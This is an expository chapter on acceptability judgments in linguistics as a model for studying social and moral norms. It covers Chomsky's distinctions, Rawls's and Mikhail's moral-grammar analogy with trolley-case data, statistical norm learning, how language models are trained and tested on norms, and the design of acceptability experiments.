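# Grammatical acceptability judgments as a model for how AI learns and is tested on social norms

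## Grammatical, social and moral norms, and how a language model is trained

Linguists work out the unwritten rules of a language largely by asking its speakers how acceptable particular sentences sound. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and some have extended it from grammar to manners and morals. The extension rests on a comparison the philosopher John Rawls drew in 1971 between knowing a language and knowing how to behave.

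The comparison covers grammatical, social and moral judgments. "She explained me the problem" sounds slightly off to most native English speakers, though it is easy to understand. Wearing shoes in the living room is acceptable in many American homes but rude in Japanese ones. Pushing a child off a swing because you want a turn is wrong. Most readers make all three judgments immediately, but few could state the rule about "explain" that the first example breaks.

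On the general account of norms that Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024) give in *Normativity*, the verdicts all appeal to a standard rather than a taste. Someone who dislikes coriander doesn't think other people are wrong to eat it, but someone who winces at "explained me" does think the speaker has made a mistake. Unlike the law of gravity, norms can also be broken, as when a guest keeps his shoes on. They usually depend on the setting too. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of hitting somebody, which is fine in a boxing match but not in daily life.

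### Three kinds of norm

A grammatical norm is a standard for how words may combine in a language. In English, the article goes before the noun, so a speaker who says "book the" has broken a rule, even if no one taught them that rule. Grammatical norms are the rules speakers follow, which have little to do with a style guide's advice on split infinitives.

A social norm is a shared, often unwritten standard of how to behave in a given situation. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) include how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. Children learn many of these norms without anyone deliberately teaching them, much as they learn word order. Some theorists describe social norms as a grammar of social interactions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains the idea, a system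 of norms, like a grammar, defines what is acceptable in a group, and nobody designed either one.

On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm in this sense, even though nearly everyone does it, because people would go on doing it whatever their neighbors did. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone acts on it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik, an East African people, hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. Their evasions make sense only if the duty to share was still in force, yet counting how often people shared would have missed it. This difference between norms and common behavior matters for a program that learns from a written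 record of what people do and say.

A moral norm is a standard of right and wrong that people usually think applies regardless of what a community accepts. The psychologist Elliot Turiel based a test for children on this feature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. The experimenter tells a child about a pupil who does something wrong, such as hitting another pupil or coming to school in pajamas. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. By their fourth birthday, most children judge that wearing pajamas is fine if the principal allows it, but that hitting is still wrong.

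Researchers disagree about how well this distinction holds across cultures. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt, among others, have argued that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters than Turiel's own definition, which focuses on harm, justice and rights, would allow. The definition above is therefore based on how people treat a norm, and leaves open which norms they treat that way.

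### Acceptability and grammaticality

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, set out to separate the strings of words that are sentences of English from the strings that are not. His best-known example is a pair:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both strings are nonsense, so meaning cannot explain why only the first is grammatical. Chomsky argued that frequency cannot explain it either, since it was fair to assume that nobody had ever uttered any part of them. Yet an English speaker reads the first with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list, with falling intonation on every word. Speakers also learn and remember the first much more easily. Chomsky concluded that grammar does not rest on meaning, and that, for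 certain fundamental questions about sentence structure, "probabilistic models give no particular insight". Language models are probabilistic models, and much of the later work on how well they capture grammar in effect disputes that claim.

In 1957 Chomsky explained "grammatical" as "acceptable to a native speaker". Eight years later, *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* distinguished the two. An utterance is acceptable if people find it natural, understand it immediately and do not think it bizarre. It is grammatical if the rules of the language generate it, however it strikes the listener. For example, "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" obeys the rules of English, but the listener has nearly forgotten "called" by the time "up" arrives. Nesting one clause inside another makes a sentence even less acceptable. "The letter that the clerk that the firm hired lost was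 mine" breaks no rule (the firm hired the clerk, the clerk lost the letter, the letter was mine), but most readers need to read it twice. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to the limits of memory. By the same definition, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but not very acceptable, because it is bizarre.

In the chapters that follow, acceptability means how natural or well-formed a sentence seems to a speaker, which is usually a matter of degree. Grammaticality means whether the sentence conforms to the rules of the language. Nobody observes grammaticality directly. A linguist infers it from patterns of acceptability, after allowing for length, strange meanings and whatever else might put a listener off. (Chomsky thought that grammaticality came in degrees as well. Other linguists hold that a sentence either fits the grammar or doesn't, and that only the reactions are graded.)

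Chomsky draws a broader distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of it, including false starts, distractions and changes of plan. Grammaticality belongs to competence and acceptability to performance. The distinction applies to manners as well. A hungry guest may know that it is rude to start eating before the host sits down and do it anyway. The distinction also explains why linguists ask people to react to sentences rather than recite rules. For Chomsky, a grammar describes what speakers know, and speakers can be quite wrong when they describe that knowledge.

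Writers on AI sometimes use "competence" and "performance" differently from Chomsky. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Chomsky's worry was that people know more than their behavior shows, whereas the worry in the *Nature* paper is that a system might give good answers for reasons that have nothing to do with morality.

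### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, word fragment) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, to make the word that actually comes next slightly more probable. Nobody needs to label a sentence as ungrammatical or an act as wrong. If the model learns anything about grammar or morality, it does so because the information helps it predict words.

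In 1957, Chomsky used the fragment "I saw a fragile" to argue against statistical accounts of grammar. A person who has never seen "whale" or "of" after those words will still recognize immediately that "whale" continues the sentence grammatically and "of" does not. A model that only counted past sequences would give both words a probability of zero. A modern model can do better because its internal numbers reflect every context in its training text, and in English an adjective after "a" is followed by a noun far more often than by "of". In an invented example, a model gives "vase" a probability of 5 in 100, "whale" 1 in 50,000 and "of" 1 in 10 million. "Whale" is then 200 times as probable as "of", which matches the person's judgment.

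But in the same figures, "vase" is 2,500 times as probable as "whale", even though the two are equally grammatical. That gap is larger here than the one between good grammar and bad. A model's probabilities reflect grammar, but also how common the words are and how often people write about such things.

Sentence probability extends the calculation from one word to a whole string. The probability of the string is the product of the probabilities at each step, and because the product soon becomes tiny, researchers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

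log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + log P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …

A sentence's probability also depends on its words and what it describes, so researchers often isolate grammar by comparing minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested. "The keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table" share nearly all their words and describe the same scene, so a difference in their probabilities probably reflects subject-verb agreement.

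After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if filling in a questionnaire. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good replies, on feedback about which of its replies people prefer, and on rewards for reaching a desired result. They also use this stage to deliberately influence what it will say about insults, theft or medical advice. Any moral view that a finished chatbot expresses may therefore come from the pretraining text, from the developer's corrections or from both, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

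Post-training makes a second kind of measurement practical. A researcher can ask the model, "How natural is this sentence, from 1 to 7?" or "Is it rude to do this?" The model's answer in words is a prompted judgment. This method seems closer to what linguists do when they ask people about sentences, but answering such a question is a different task from assigning a probability to a sentence, and a model might do well at one and badly at the other. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the norm, or only that it handles this form of question poorly, so the problem of distinguishing competence from performance arises here too.

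### Three claims that can come apart

People who compare social and moral norms to grammar may be making any of three claims. The method claim is that the tools for testing grammatical knowledge also work for testing knowledge of norms. The learning claim is that models acquire social and moral norms the way they acquire grammar. The correctness claim is that agreement with human judgments shows that a model's verdicts are right.

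None of these claims follows from the others. For example, if a developer typed an entire etiquette manual into a model's instructions, minimal pairs of polite and impolite scenes might still measure very accurately which norms the model can apply. The method claim would then hold, but the learning claim would fail, because the model would be getting its manners from the manual rather than from predicting text, which is how it learned grammar.

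The learning claim can also hold when a test based on raw sentence probability suggests otherwise. Edited print contains few blatantly ungrammatical sentences but many reports of theft. A model could learn the norm against stealing from ordinary text, just as it learned word order, and still give "he stole the wallet" a higher probability than "he admired the wallet". A researcher using that test would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't learned the norm.

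Suppose that all the training text comes from a slaveholding society whose writers take slavery for granted. The model learns that society's moral standards as well as its spelling. A well-designed test accurately measures the standards the model has learned. The model's judgment that one person may own another matches the writers' judgment, but it is still wrong.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point using arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would get a perfect score for agreement with people but would not be competent at mathematics.

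The word "moral" makes it easy to mistake agreement for correctness. It can describe what is in fact good or bad or, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, what people judge to be good or bad. Turiel's questions show that a child has made a moral judgment rather than a judgment about convention, but they don't show that the judgment is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in Turiel's tradition have sometimes written as though the questions showed this too.

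Treating what people judge acceptable as correct does little harm in grammar. Chomsky held that any proposed test of grammatical knowledge must itself agree with the native speaker's intuition in the clear cases, and it is hard to see what else could make "book the" bad English. Etiquette looks similar, provided the test uses judgments from the right community. For moral norms, the claim to correctness needs its own argument, because it is contested whether moral truth depends on usage in anything like this way.

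The question matters in practice because developers and researchers test AI systems on norms largely by comparing the systems' verdicts with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Anyone who concludes from a high score on such a test that a model is fit to give moral advice has assumed the correctness claim, usually without saying so.

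## Arguments that moral judgment resembles knowledge of grammar

Rawls compared morality with grammar in a short passage of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A linguist, he wrote, tries to formulate principles that "make the same discriminations as the native speaker". Rawls thought that a moral philosopher similarly looks for principles that would produce people's judgments about which arrangements are just or unjust. Linguists had needed theories far more elaborate than the rules in school grammars, and Rawls expected common-sense maxims to be just as inadequate for describing the sense of justice.

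Rawls used the comparison to defend the "original position", an imaginary meeting where people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. People can call a tax unfair without consulting such a meeting, just as they can speak without consulting a linguist's theory. The philosopher Ron Mallon makes this point in a comment published with *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, a chapter by the psychologists Hauser, Young and Cushman that quotes Rawls's passage on grammar at length. Mallon notes that Rawls goes straight from grammar to defending the original position.

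Rawls also set aside judgments that people make when they are frightened, upset or likely to gain from the answer, much as a linguist discounts slips of the tongue. But he allowed people to revise the remaining judgments to fit moral principles, whereas linguists don't tell native speakers to revise their grammar. The philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer objected that matching people's judgments could not show that a moral principle was correct.

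### From a comparison to an innate moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser developed the comparison into a psychological theory, proposing that all humans share a universal moral grammar, an innate and largely unconscious set of principles for judging acts, which each culture adjusts. They modeled this on Chomsky's universal grammar, the principles he argued every child brings to learning a language.

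The argument starts from the fact that speakers can judge any number of sentences they have never heard. A brain cannot store a verdict on each one, so it must contain a finite method for working them out. Mikhail applies the same reasoning to acts in his 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition*, as Phelan's review explains. Few people have considered whether a dentist may read a sedated patient's text messages, but most would have an answer immediately. This shows that people generalize, but not that they use rules to do it, because someone who compared each new act with remembered examples could also judge endless new cases.

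People often cannot state the principles behind their moral judgments. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three experiments in which 125 men and women, aged 18 to 60, judged whether various acts were permissible. The subjects largely agreed about the acts, and men's judgments matched women's. But they disagreed widely about the reasons, and they consistently failed to state principles that would account for their judgments. Small changes in wording shifted their intuitions, which often puzzled them. Mikhail and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's operative principles, which produce her judgments, from her express principles, which she gives when asked to explain them.

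If people have no conscious access to a principle, they can hardly teach it to their children explicitly. Mikhail and colleagues proposed that such principles come from an innate faculty. They based this on the poverty of the stimulus argument in linguistics, which holds that learners know more than their experience could have taught them, so some of the knowledge must be innate. Hauser and colleagues illustrate the argument with the contraction of "is". English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Nobody teaches children this exception, yet young children don't make the mistake.

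Dwyer based a moral version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument on Turiel's finding that young children treat hitting differently from wearing pajamas to school. She argued that scolding alone cannot teach children this distinction, because parents scold them for both kinds of offense and seldom explain how they differ.

People learn many things that nobody teaches them, such as a regional accent, so moral knowledge could be untaught without being innate. Nativists, who think it is innate, must also show that a good general-purpose learner couldn't acquire it from everything a child sees and overhears. Hauser and colleagues list this as an open question, and Phelan complains that Mikhail's book has no extended discussion of how people acquire moral knowledge.

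The theory also has to allow for differences between moral codes. Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that grammars vary through parameters, a limited set of options settled by experience, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. Hauser and colleagues suggest that incest prohibitions could vary in a similar way. The default setting would forbid sex with anyone from a first cousin to a parent or sibling, and the local culture could change, to some extent, which relatives are included.

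### A trolley pair, worked through

Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, a family of thought experiments that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In one of Mikhail's versions, a runaway train is heading for five workers, and a bystander called Hank can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, Ian can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. Both actions would kill one person and save five, but most people say Hank may act and Ian may not.

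On Mikhail's account, as Phelan sets it out, people reach these verdicts by unconsciously building up a description of the act:

1. They put the events in order of time.
2. They work out which events caused which. Hank throws the switch, the train turns, and it misses five people and hits one.
3. They mark each effect as good or bad.
4. They fill in what the person intended, which the story usually leaves out. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, they presume good will, so they take Hank to be aiming at the rescue.
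5. They classify the bad effects in roughly legal terms, as battery (harmful contact) or homicide, and sort them into means, ends and side effects.
6. They apply moral rules to the result.

For Hank and Ian, the finished descriptions look like this:

| | Hank | Ian |
|---|---|---|
| End | Saving five workers | Saving five workers |
| Means | Throwing a switch, turning a train | Touching a man, throwing him off a bridge, causing a train to hit him |
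| Side effects | The train hits a man and kills him | The man dies |
| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

A rule against intentional battery prohibits what Ian does, because each of his means is a battery. Mikhail bases his analysis on battery rather than homicide because Ian needs the man's body to stop the train but doesn't need the man to die. Hank's means are harmless in themselves, and the rest of his case falls under the principle of double effect. This principle permits an otherwise forbidden act if the person directly intends only the good effects, the good outweighs the bad, and no morally better option exists.

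Mikhail's account is specific enough to be challenged on its details. A third character, Victor, throws a switch that drops the large man off the footbridge. In Mikhail's data, 37% of people thought Victor's act permissible, compared with 10% for Ian's. Mikhail counts three batteries in Ian's act and two in Victor's, which might explain the gap. But the extra battery is Ian's touching the man, which counts as intentional only if people assume Ian knows that touching him is a battery. Phelan finds that assumption implausible. Without it, the two acts contain the same number of batteries and the gap remains unexplained.

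### Verdicts and reasons on the web

Hauser and colleagues tested trolley cases on a much larger group through a website called the Moral Sense Test. More than 30,000 people from 120 countries visited it in its first year, 2003–2004. The first analysis covered about 5,000 of them, mostly from English-speaking countries. Visitors answered four trolley dilemmas and a control question with an obvious answer, included to check that they were reading carefully. The researchers counted only each person's response to the first dilemma, in case people made their later answers consistent with earlier ones.

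One pair of scenarios closely resembled those of Hank and Ian. Of those who read about Denise, 89% said she may turn a trolley onto a side track. Only 11% said Frank may push a man off a footbridge. The difference appeared in every demographic group large enough to test, although it fell just short of statistical significance among the 16 respondents from Ireland.

Pushing a man is also more violent than pulling a lever, so comparing these cases doesn't isolate the distinction between means and side effects. The cases of Ned and Oscar are closer to a minimal pair. Each can divert a trolley onto a loop of track that leads back to the five people. In Ned's case, a heavy man on the loop will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. In Oscar's case, a heavy object will slow it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Both would kill one man by throwing a switch, but only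 Ned needs the trolley to hit the man. Among respondents, 55% said Ned may throw the switch and 72% said Oscar may.

The researchers then asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why. They marked the answers leniently, counting a justification as sufficient if it correctly named any factual difference between the cases and based the judgment on it. Even so, only 30% of people gave a sufficient justification for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. Some called their judgment a gut feeling. Others appealed to the number of lives saved in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without reconciling the two.

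In a later study of about 300 people, the same researchers tested three principles with 18 pairs of dilemmas and found the expected difference in 17. When participants explained their judgments, 80% identified the distinction between acting and failing to act, 60% the distinction between touching and not touching the victim, and 30% the distinction between a means and a side effect. People can evidently state some moral principles more readily than others. Most can say that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but hardly any English speaker could give the rule about "Joe's".

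To test whether people outside the English-speaking internet would make the same judgments, Hauser and colleagues worked with the anthropologist Frank Marlowe to adapt the dilemmas for the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, replacing the trolley with stampeding elephants. Marlowe's preliminary data showed similar verdicts and similar difficulty in justifying them. In his commentary on the chapter, the philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that the web respondents from other countries knew English and owned or used computers, so they were probably much like the Americans. The researchers also had not reported the percentages for each country. Respondents in two countries could both be more lenient toward Denise than toward Frank and still differ greatly in how many would let Frank push.

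### Objections and replies

People agree much less about trolley cases than about basic grammar. Phelan points out that ordinary speakers overwhelmingly agree with one another, and with linguists, about which sentences are grammatical. In the data Mikhail uses, 52% thought it wrong for Ned to throw the switch and 62% thought it permissible for Oscar. Mikhail treats the majority's answer as the considered judgment in each case, so Ned's act counts as wrong and Oscar's as permissible, as the principle of double effect requires. But in the web survey, 55% thought Ned's act permissible. If the majority's answer shows what people's moral competence contains, the two samples lead to opposite conclusions about Ned. The gap between Ned and Oscar appears in both samples, so the distinction between means and side effects seems to influence people, but it looks more like one consideration among several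 than a decisive rule.

Mallon objects that a principle can fit people's verdicts perfectly without being represented in their minds. He borrows an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. The principle of double effect requires that the good outweigh the bad and that the person not intend the bad. One mental system might weigh the good against the bad while another reacts to intended harm. Together they would produce the same verdicts, though neither need be specifically moral. Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction between fitting people's verdicts and being represented in their minds. They say they are looking for the principles in people's minds and that describing the verdicts is the first step. They add that they cannot yet tell whether their three principles belong to a moral faculty or to the general systems that supply its input.

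Prinz doubts that the principles are unconscious. People may have consciously accessible rules of different strengths, for instance that killing someone intentionally is horrible and that letting someone die is pretty bad. On his account, people struggle to explain their trolley verdicts because researchers ask them for a principle that reconciles two cases, and people never used such a principle. Frank's push is a typical killing, vivid and violent, so the feeling against killing is stronger than the wish to help five people. The wish to help is stronger in Denise's case because pulling a lever is a poor example of killing. Ned has to intend that the trolley hit the man, which makes his case more like a typical killing than Oscar's.

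Prinz also denies that children lack moral instruction. They usually learn grammar with little correction, but adults constantly punish and scold them for bad behavior. According to a 2012 piece in New Scientist, Prinz says that parents correct children between the ages of 2 and 10 about every eight minutes of waking life. These corrections don't cover trolley problems, but Prinz thinks that children extrapolate from the cases they do meet, imitating their parents' anger and coming to feel bad about the acts that provoke it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2010 that adults also organize the surroundings in which children learn.

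Moral differences also don't look much like parameters. Prinz notes that cultures have permitted harm to animals, children, criminals, outsiders and many other groups, and to widely varying degrees. Calling every such exception a parameter would explain nothing. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob similarly found little reason to think that moral judgment has a grammatical structure or that moral diversity comes from parameters.

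Part of the dispute is about evidence that nobody had collected. Prinz suspects that adults can pick up a second morality, for example after a religious conversion, more easily than a second language. Hauser and colleagues answer that no one has systematically compared how people acquire first and second moral systems. Prinz and Mallon also point out that no known patient has lost only moral judgment. Psychopaths, for instance, have blunted emotions in general. Hauser and colleagues reply that earlier tests measured how well patients reasoned about morality, or whether they could tell moral rules from conventions, rather than their intuitive verdicts on hard cases.

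Hauser, his colleagues and several neuroscientists tested six patients with damage to a brain area that links emotion to decisions. The patients judged many dilemmas normally, but they were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man off the bridge. These results are difficult to explain if emotion produces all moral judgment or none of it.

Someone can reject a moral grammar and still accept that part of moral psychology is innate. Kelly and Stich's *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* discusses a proposal by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that people have innate mechanisms for acquiring norms from whatever community surrounds them. On this view, a child could be born ready to pick up rules without having any inborn rule against battery.

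### Learning moral rules from examples

Another reply to the poverty of the stimulus argument is that a good statistical learner can learn more from a few examples than nativists suppose. Nichols and colleagues argued this in 2016 about how people learn the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. They used the size principle, which psychologists had already applied to how children learn words. Under this principle, if two rules fit the examples, the learner should favor the narrower one, and favor it more strongly as the examples accumulate.

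Imagine a nursery with an unfamiliar rule about a shelf. It might forbid putting toys on the shelf. Or it might require that no toys be there, in which case a child also breaks it by leaving a toy that someone else put there. Suppose that 10 kinds of behavior would break the narrow rule and 20 would break the broad one. If the scoldings a child hears are a random sample of the violations, then

P(examples, given the rule) = (1 / number of kinds of violation)^(number of examples)

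After five scoldings, all for putting a toy on the shelf, the evidence is (20/10)^5, or 32, times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one. The child can infer that leaving a toy there is fine, even though nobody has told her so, because if it were forbidden, she would probably have heard someone scolded for it by now.

Nichols and colleagues found that adults learning a new rule can infer an unstated distinction from the pattern of examples. When every sample violation showed someone causing a result, participants tended to think the rule did not cover merely allowing it. When the samples included people who had allowed the result, participants read the rule more broadly. These participants were adults who already had moral rules, so the results do not establish that small children acquire their first moral rules the same way.

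Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, apply statistical learning to a different part of morality, how much weight to give to different people's interests. They represent a person's moral theory as a set of weights. In simplified form:

value of an outcome to A = A's own welfare + (A's weight for B × B's welfare) + (A's weight for C × C's welfare) + …

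In the full model, A cares about B's overall utility, which may include the welfare of people B cares about. Suppose a job would be worth 10 units of welfare to an employer's brother and 30 to a stranger. An employer who gives the brother's welfare a weight of 0.9 and the stranger's a weight of 0.1 gets 9 from hiring the brother and 3 from hiring the stranger, and so hires the brother. With equal weights, the employer would hire the stranger. Some societies call hiring the brother nepotism, and others call it a duty.

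A child who sees the brother get the job can infer the weights behind that choice. She does this by hierarchical Bayesian inference, estimating particular preferences and the general principles behind them at the same time. If an aunt lends money to a cousin and a neighbor hires his sister, both observations raise the child's estimate of how much weight people around her give to relatives in general. She can then predict how someone will treat a relative she has never met. Each observation is weak evidence, but together they tell her more because they all bear on the same few principles.

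People can learn what others value without sharing those values, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two ways learners set their own weights. Learners move toward the values of people they care about, such as their parents. They also adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. Someone who grows fond of one member of a group she had disregarded may then give the whole group more weight. This helps explain how a generation can end up with values that few of their parents held.

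Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explore the model through simulations, which show that such learning is possible in principle but not that children do it. They treat the capacity and inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal human core that learning builds on, and they compare their account with principles and parameters in linguistics. Hauser and colleagues agree that people represent actions, causes and intentions with general systems that aren't specific to morality. The remaining dispute is whether people also have innate, specifically moral principles that operate on those representations.

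### What a learner without a moral faculty should be able to do

Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the comparison. In the strong version, morality works like language, with dedicated machinery, innate principles and unconscious rules. In the weak version, linguistics is only a source of good questions about moral judgment, and it matters little whether the two faculties are alike. Their evidence supports the weak version much better. The controlled pairs of dilemmas revealed distinctions that people make but cannot always explain, which supports using linguistics as a guide to studying moral judgment. But people's agreement on the verdicts is little evidence of where those distinctions come from, so it cannot support a claim about how people learn them.

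Later work mostly relies on the weak version too. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010), which shares two of the chapter's three authors, argues that moral judgment draws on several systems. *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty* (Kürthy, 2019) still defends the comparison as the most productive framework for studying moral thought.

Strong nativism makes a testable prediction about a learner that has no built-in moral principles but gets the same evidence as a child. The learner should pick up the rules that people state and be able to judge cases similar to those it has already met. It should have trouble with new cases that depend on a distinction nobody has explained to it, such as the one between Ned and Oscar. Nichols or Kleiman-Weiner would expect it to make that distinction if its examples reflected it and the learner could represent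 what people cause and intend. Prinz holds that a moral judgment partly consists of an emotion, so on his view a learner without emotions might accurately predict what people call wrong without ever judging anything to be wrong itself.

The learner's success would show that the evidence was rich enough after all, but not that children manage without a moral faculty, since they might reach the same verdicts in a different way. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the learner might lack an understanding of intentions rather than a moral principle.

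A more telling test would reverse the evidence by raising children in a community that condemns harm done as a side effect more severely than the same harm done as a means. If people have an innate bias the other way, the children should find this code harder to learn than the familiar one, and might drift back toward it. A purely statistical learner with no prior preference should learn both codes equally well from equally good examples. Running this test on children would be unethical, but researchers can choose what text a language model learns from.

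## How experiments measure what people find acceptable

To test whether a learner has picked up a community's norms, researchers need a record of what people in that community accept. For decades linguists compiled it informally from their own reactions and those of a few colleagues. Since the late 1990s, more of them have run formal experiments with people who have no training in linguistics.

Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, compare acceptability to loudness or pain. People can perceive and report it, but nobody can measure it directly. The experimenter therefore has to give people a way to report how a sentence sounds and keep other reactions out of the report.

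### Four ways to ask

Linguists mostly use four tasks:

| Task | What the participant does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Calls "She explained me the problem" acceptable or unacceptable | Quick to run | People may draw the line in different places |
| Forced choice | Picks the better of "She explained me the problem" and "She explained the problem to me" | Detects small differences | Can't show whether both sentences are good or both bad |
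| Rating scale (Likert scale) | Rates the sentence from 1 to 7 | Shows the size of a difference | The step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5 |
| Magnitude estimation | Compares the sentence with a reference sentence worth 100, giving 200 if it is twice as acceptable | Allows any number of levels | People can't make the comparison |

Magnitude estimation comes from research on perception, and linguists hoped it would be more precise than a 7-point scale. But participants keep returning to a few round numbers. Sprouse (2011) found that people can't judge that one sentence is, for example, one and a half times as acceptable as another. This may be because acceptability has no zero point the way loudness has silence, since it's hard to say what a sentence with zero acceptability would be.

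The choice of task affects how many people an experiment needs. Sprouse and Almeida studied 48 contrasts from a syntax textbook, with each participant judging each sentence type once. To reach an 80% chance of detection for 95% of the contrasts, forced choice needed 11 participants and magnitude estimation needed 35.

Some effects take many more participants to detect. Linguists had noticed that sentences like "The letter that the clerk that the firm hired lost was mine" can sound better without the middle verb, "lost", even though removing it makes the sentence ungrammatical. A rating experiment failed to find this effect. Schütze and Sprouse suggest that the experiment probably had too few participants, since magnitude estimation would need at least 78 to detect the effect reliably.

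### Ruling out other explanations

Experimenters often ask people to imagine a friend saying a sentence and to judge whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. Asking whether the sentence makes sense would miss the error in "What did he wanted?", which is easy to understand. Experimenters also try to discourage participants from judging by school grammar rules or by whether the sentence is true or likely.

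Minimal pairs control for vocabulary and meaning, but a single pair might give an odd result because of one word. Schütze and Sprouse recommend eight or more versions of each construction. A researcher studying "She explained me the problem" might add "She described me the house" and "She announced me the news", each with its own control sentence. In a rating task, the researcher spreads the versions across participants so that nobody rates both sentences in a pair.

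Researchers also mix in fillers, unrelated sentences that make it harder for participants to guess what the experiment is about. Fillers can also balance the number of good and bad sentences, so that participants use the whole scale. A few practice sentences at the start, ranging from perfect to terrible, help people decide what a 1 and a 7 mean.

Even so, some people give mostly high numbers and others use only the middle of the scale. Researchers correct for this by turning each rating into a z-score:

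z = (rating − that person's average rating) / that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the person's ratings spread around their average. Suppose Ana's ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and Ben's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. A 6 from Ana and a 7 from Ben both become +1, because each is one standard deviation above that person's average.

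The z-score correction treats Ben's higher ratings as only a difference in how he uses the scale. That is reasonable when he and Ana rate similar sets of sentences. But with social norms, Ben might really disapprove of fewer things than Ana does, and z-scores would erase that difference.

### How well linguists' own judgments held up

Critics of informal methods worried that linguists' theories influenced which sentences sounded right to them. *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) checked a random sample of 150 contrasts published between 2001 and 2010 in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of theoretical linguistics. Each contrast was a pair of sentences, one of which was supposed to be worse than the other. The researchers wrote additional pairs to bring the total to eight per contrast and recruited 936 people online, 312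 for each of three tasks: forced choice, a 7-point scale and magnitude estimation.

One contrast was a duplicate, which left 149. Between 85% and 99% of the published judgments held up, depending on the task and the statistical test. Sprouse and colleagues prefer the forced-choice estimate of 95%, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points. Of the eight contrasts that failed the forced-choice test, two were reversed in all three tasks and two showed no difference in any of them.

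A later replication, which tested 100 contrasts drawn at random from the same ten years of the journal, also succeeded. The differences ranged from very large to small or nonexistent, according to the entry on *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments* in FORRT's database of replications.

Agreement between linguists and the public doesn't prove that either is right, since both could be reacting to something other than grammar. The sample also left out judgments about what a sentence can mean or whom a pronoun refers to, so it covered only about half of the journal's English examples. The 95% figure measures agreement about which of two sentences is better, not about whether either is acceptable. Similarly, both samples in the trolley experiments were more lenient toward Oscar than toward Ned, but their majorities disagreed about Ned.

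### Degrees of acceptability

Sentences chosen to illustrate a rule tend to be clearly good or clearly bad. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) wanted a less clear-cut set. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into each of Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese and back, then asked people online to rate how natural the 2,500 originals and translations were on a scale from 1 to 4. An original ending "their firepower was deadly" averaged 3.69. The Norwegian version ended "their firepower fatal" and averaged 2.40, while the Japanese version ended "firepower they were fatal" and averaged 1.18.

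Many average ratings fell in the middle of the scale, whether people chose between two options, chose among four or moved a slider. The averages from any two formats correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

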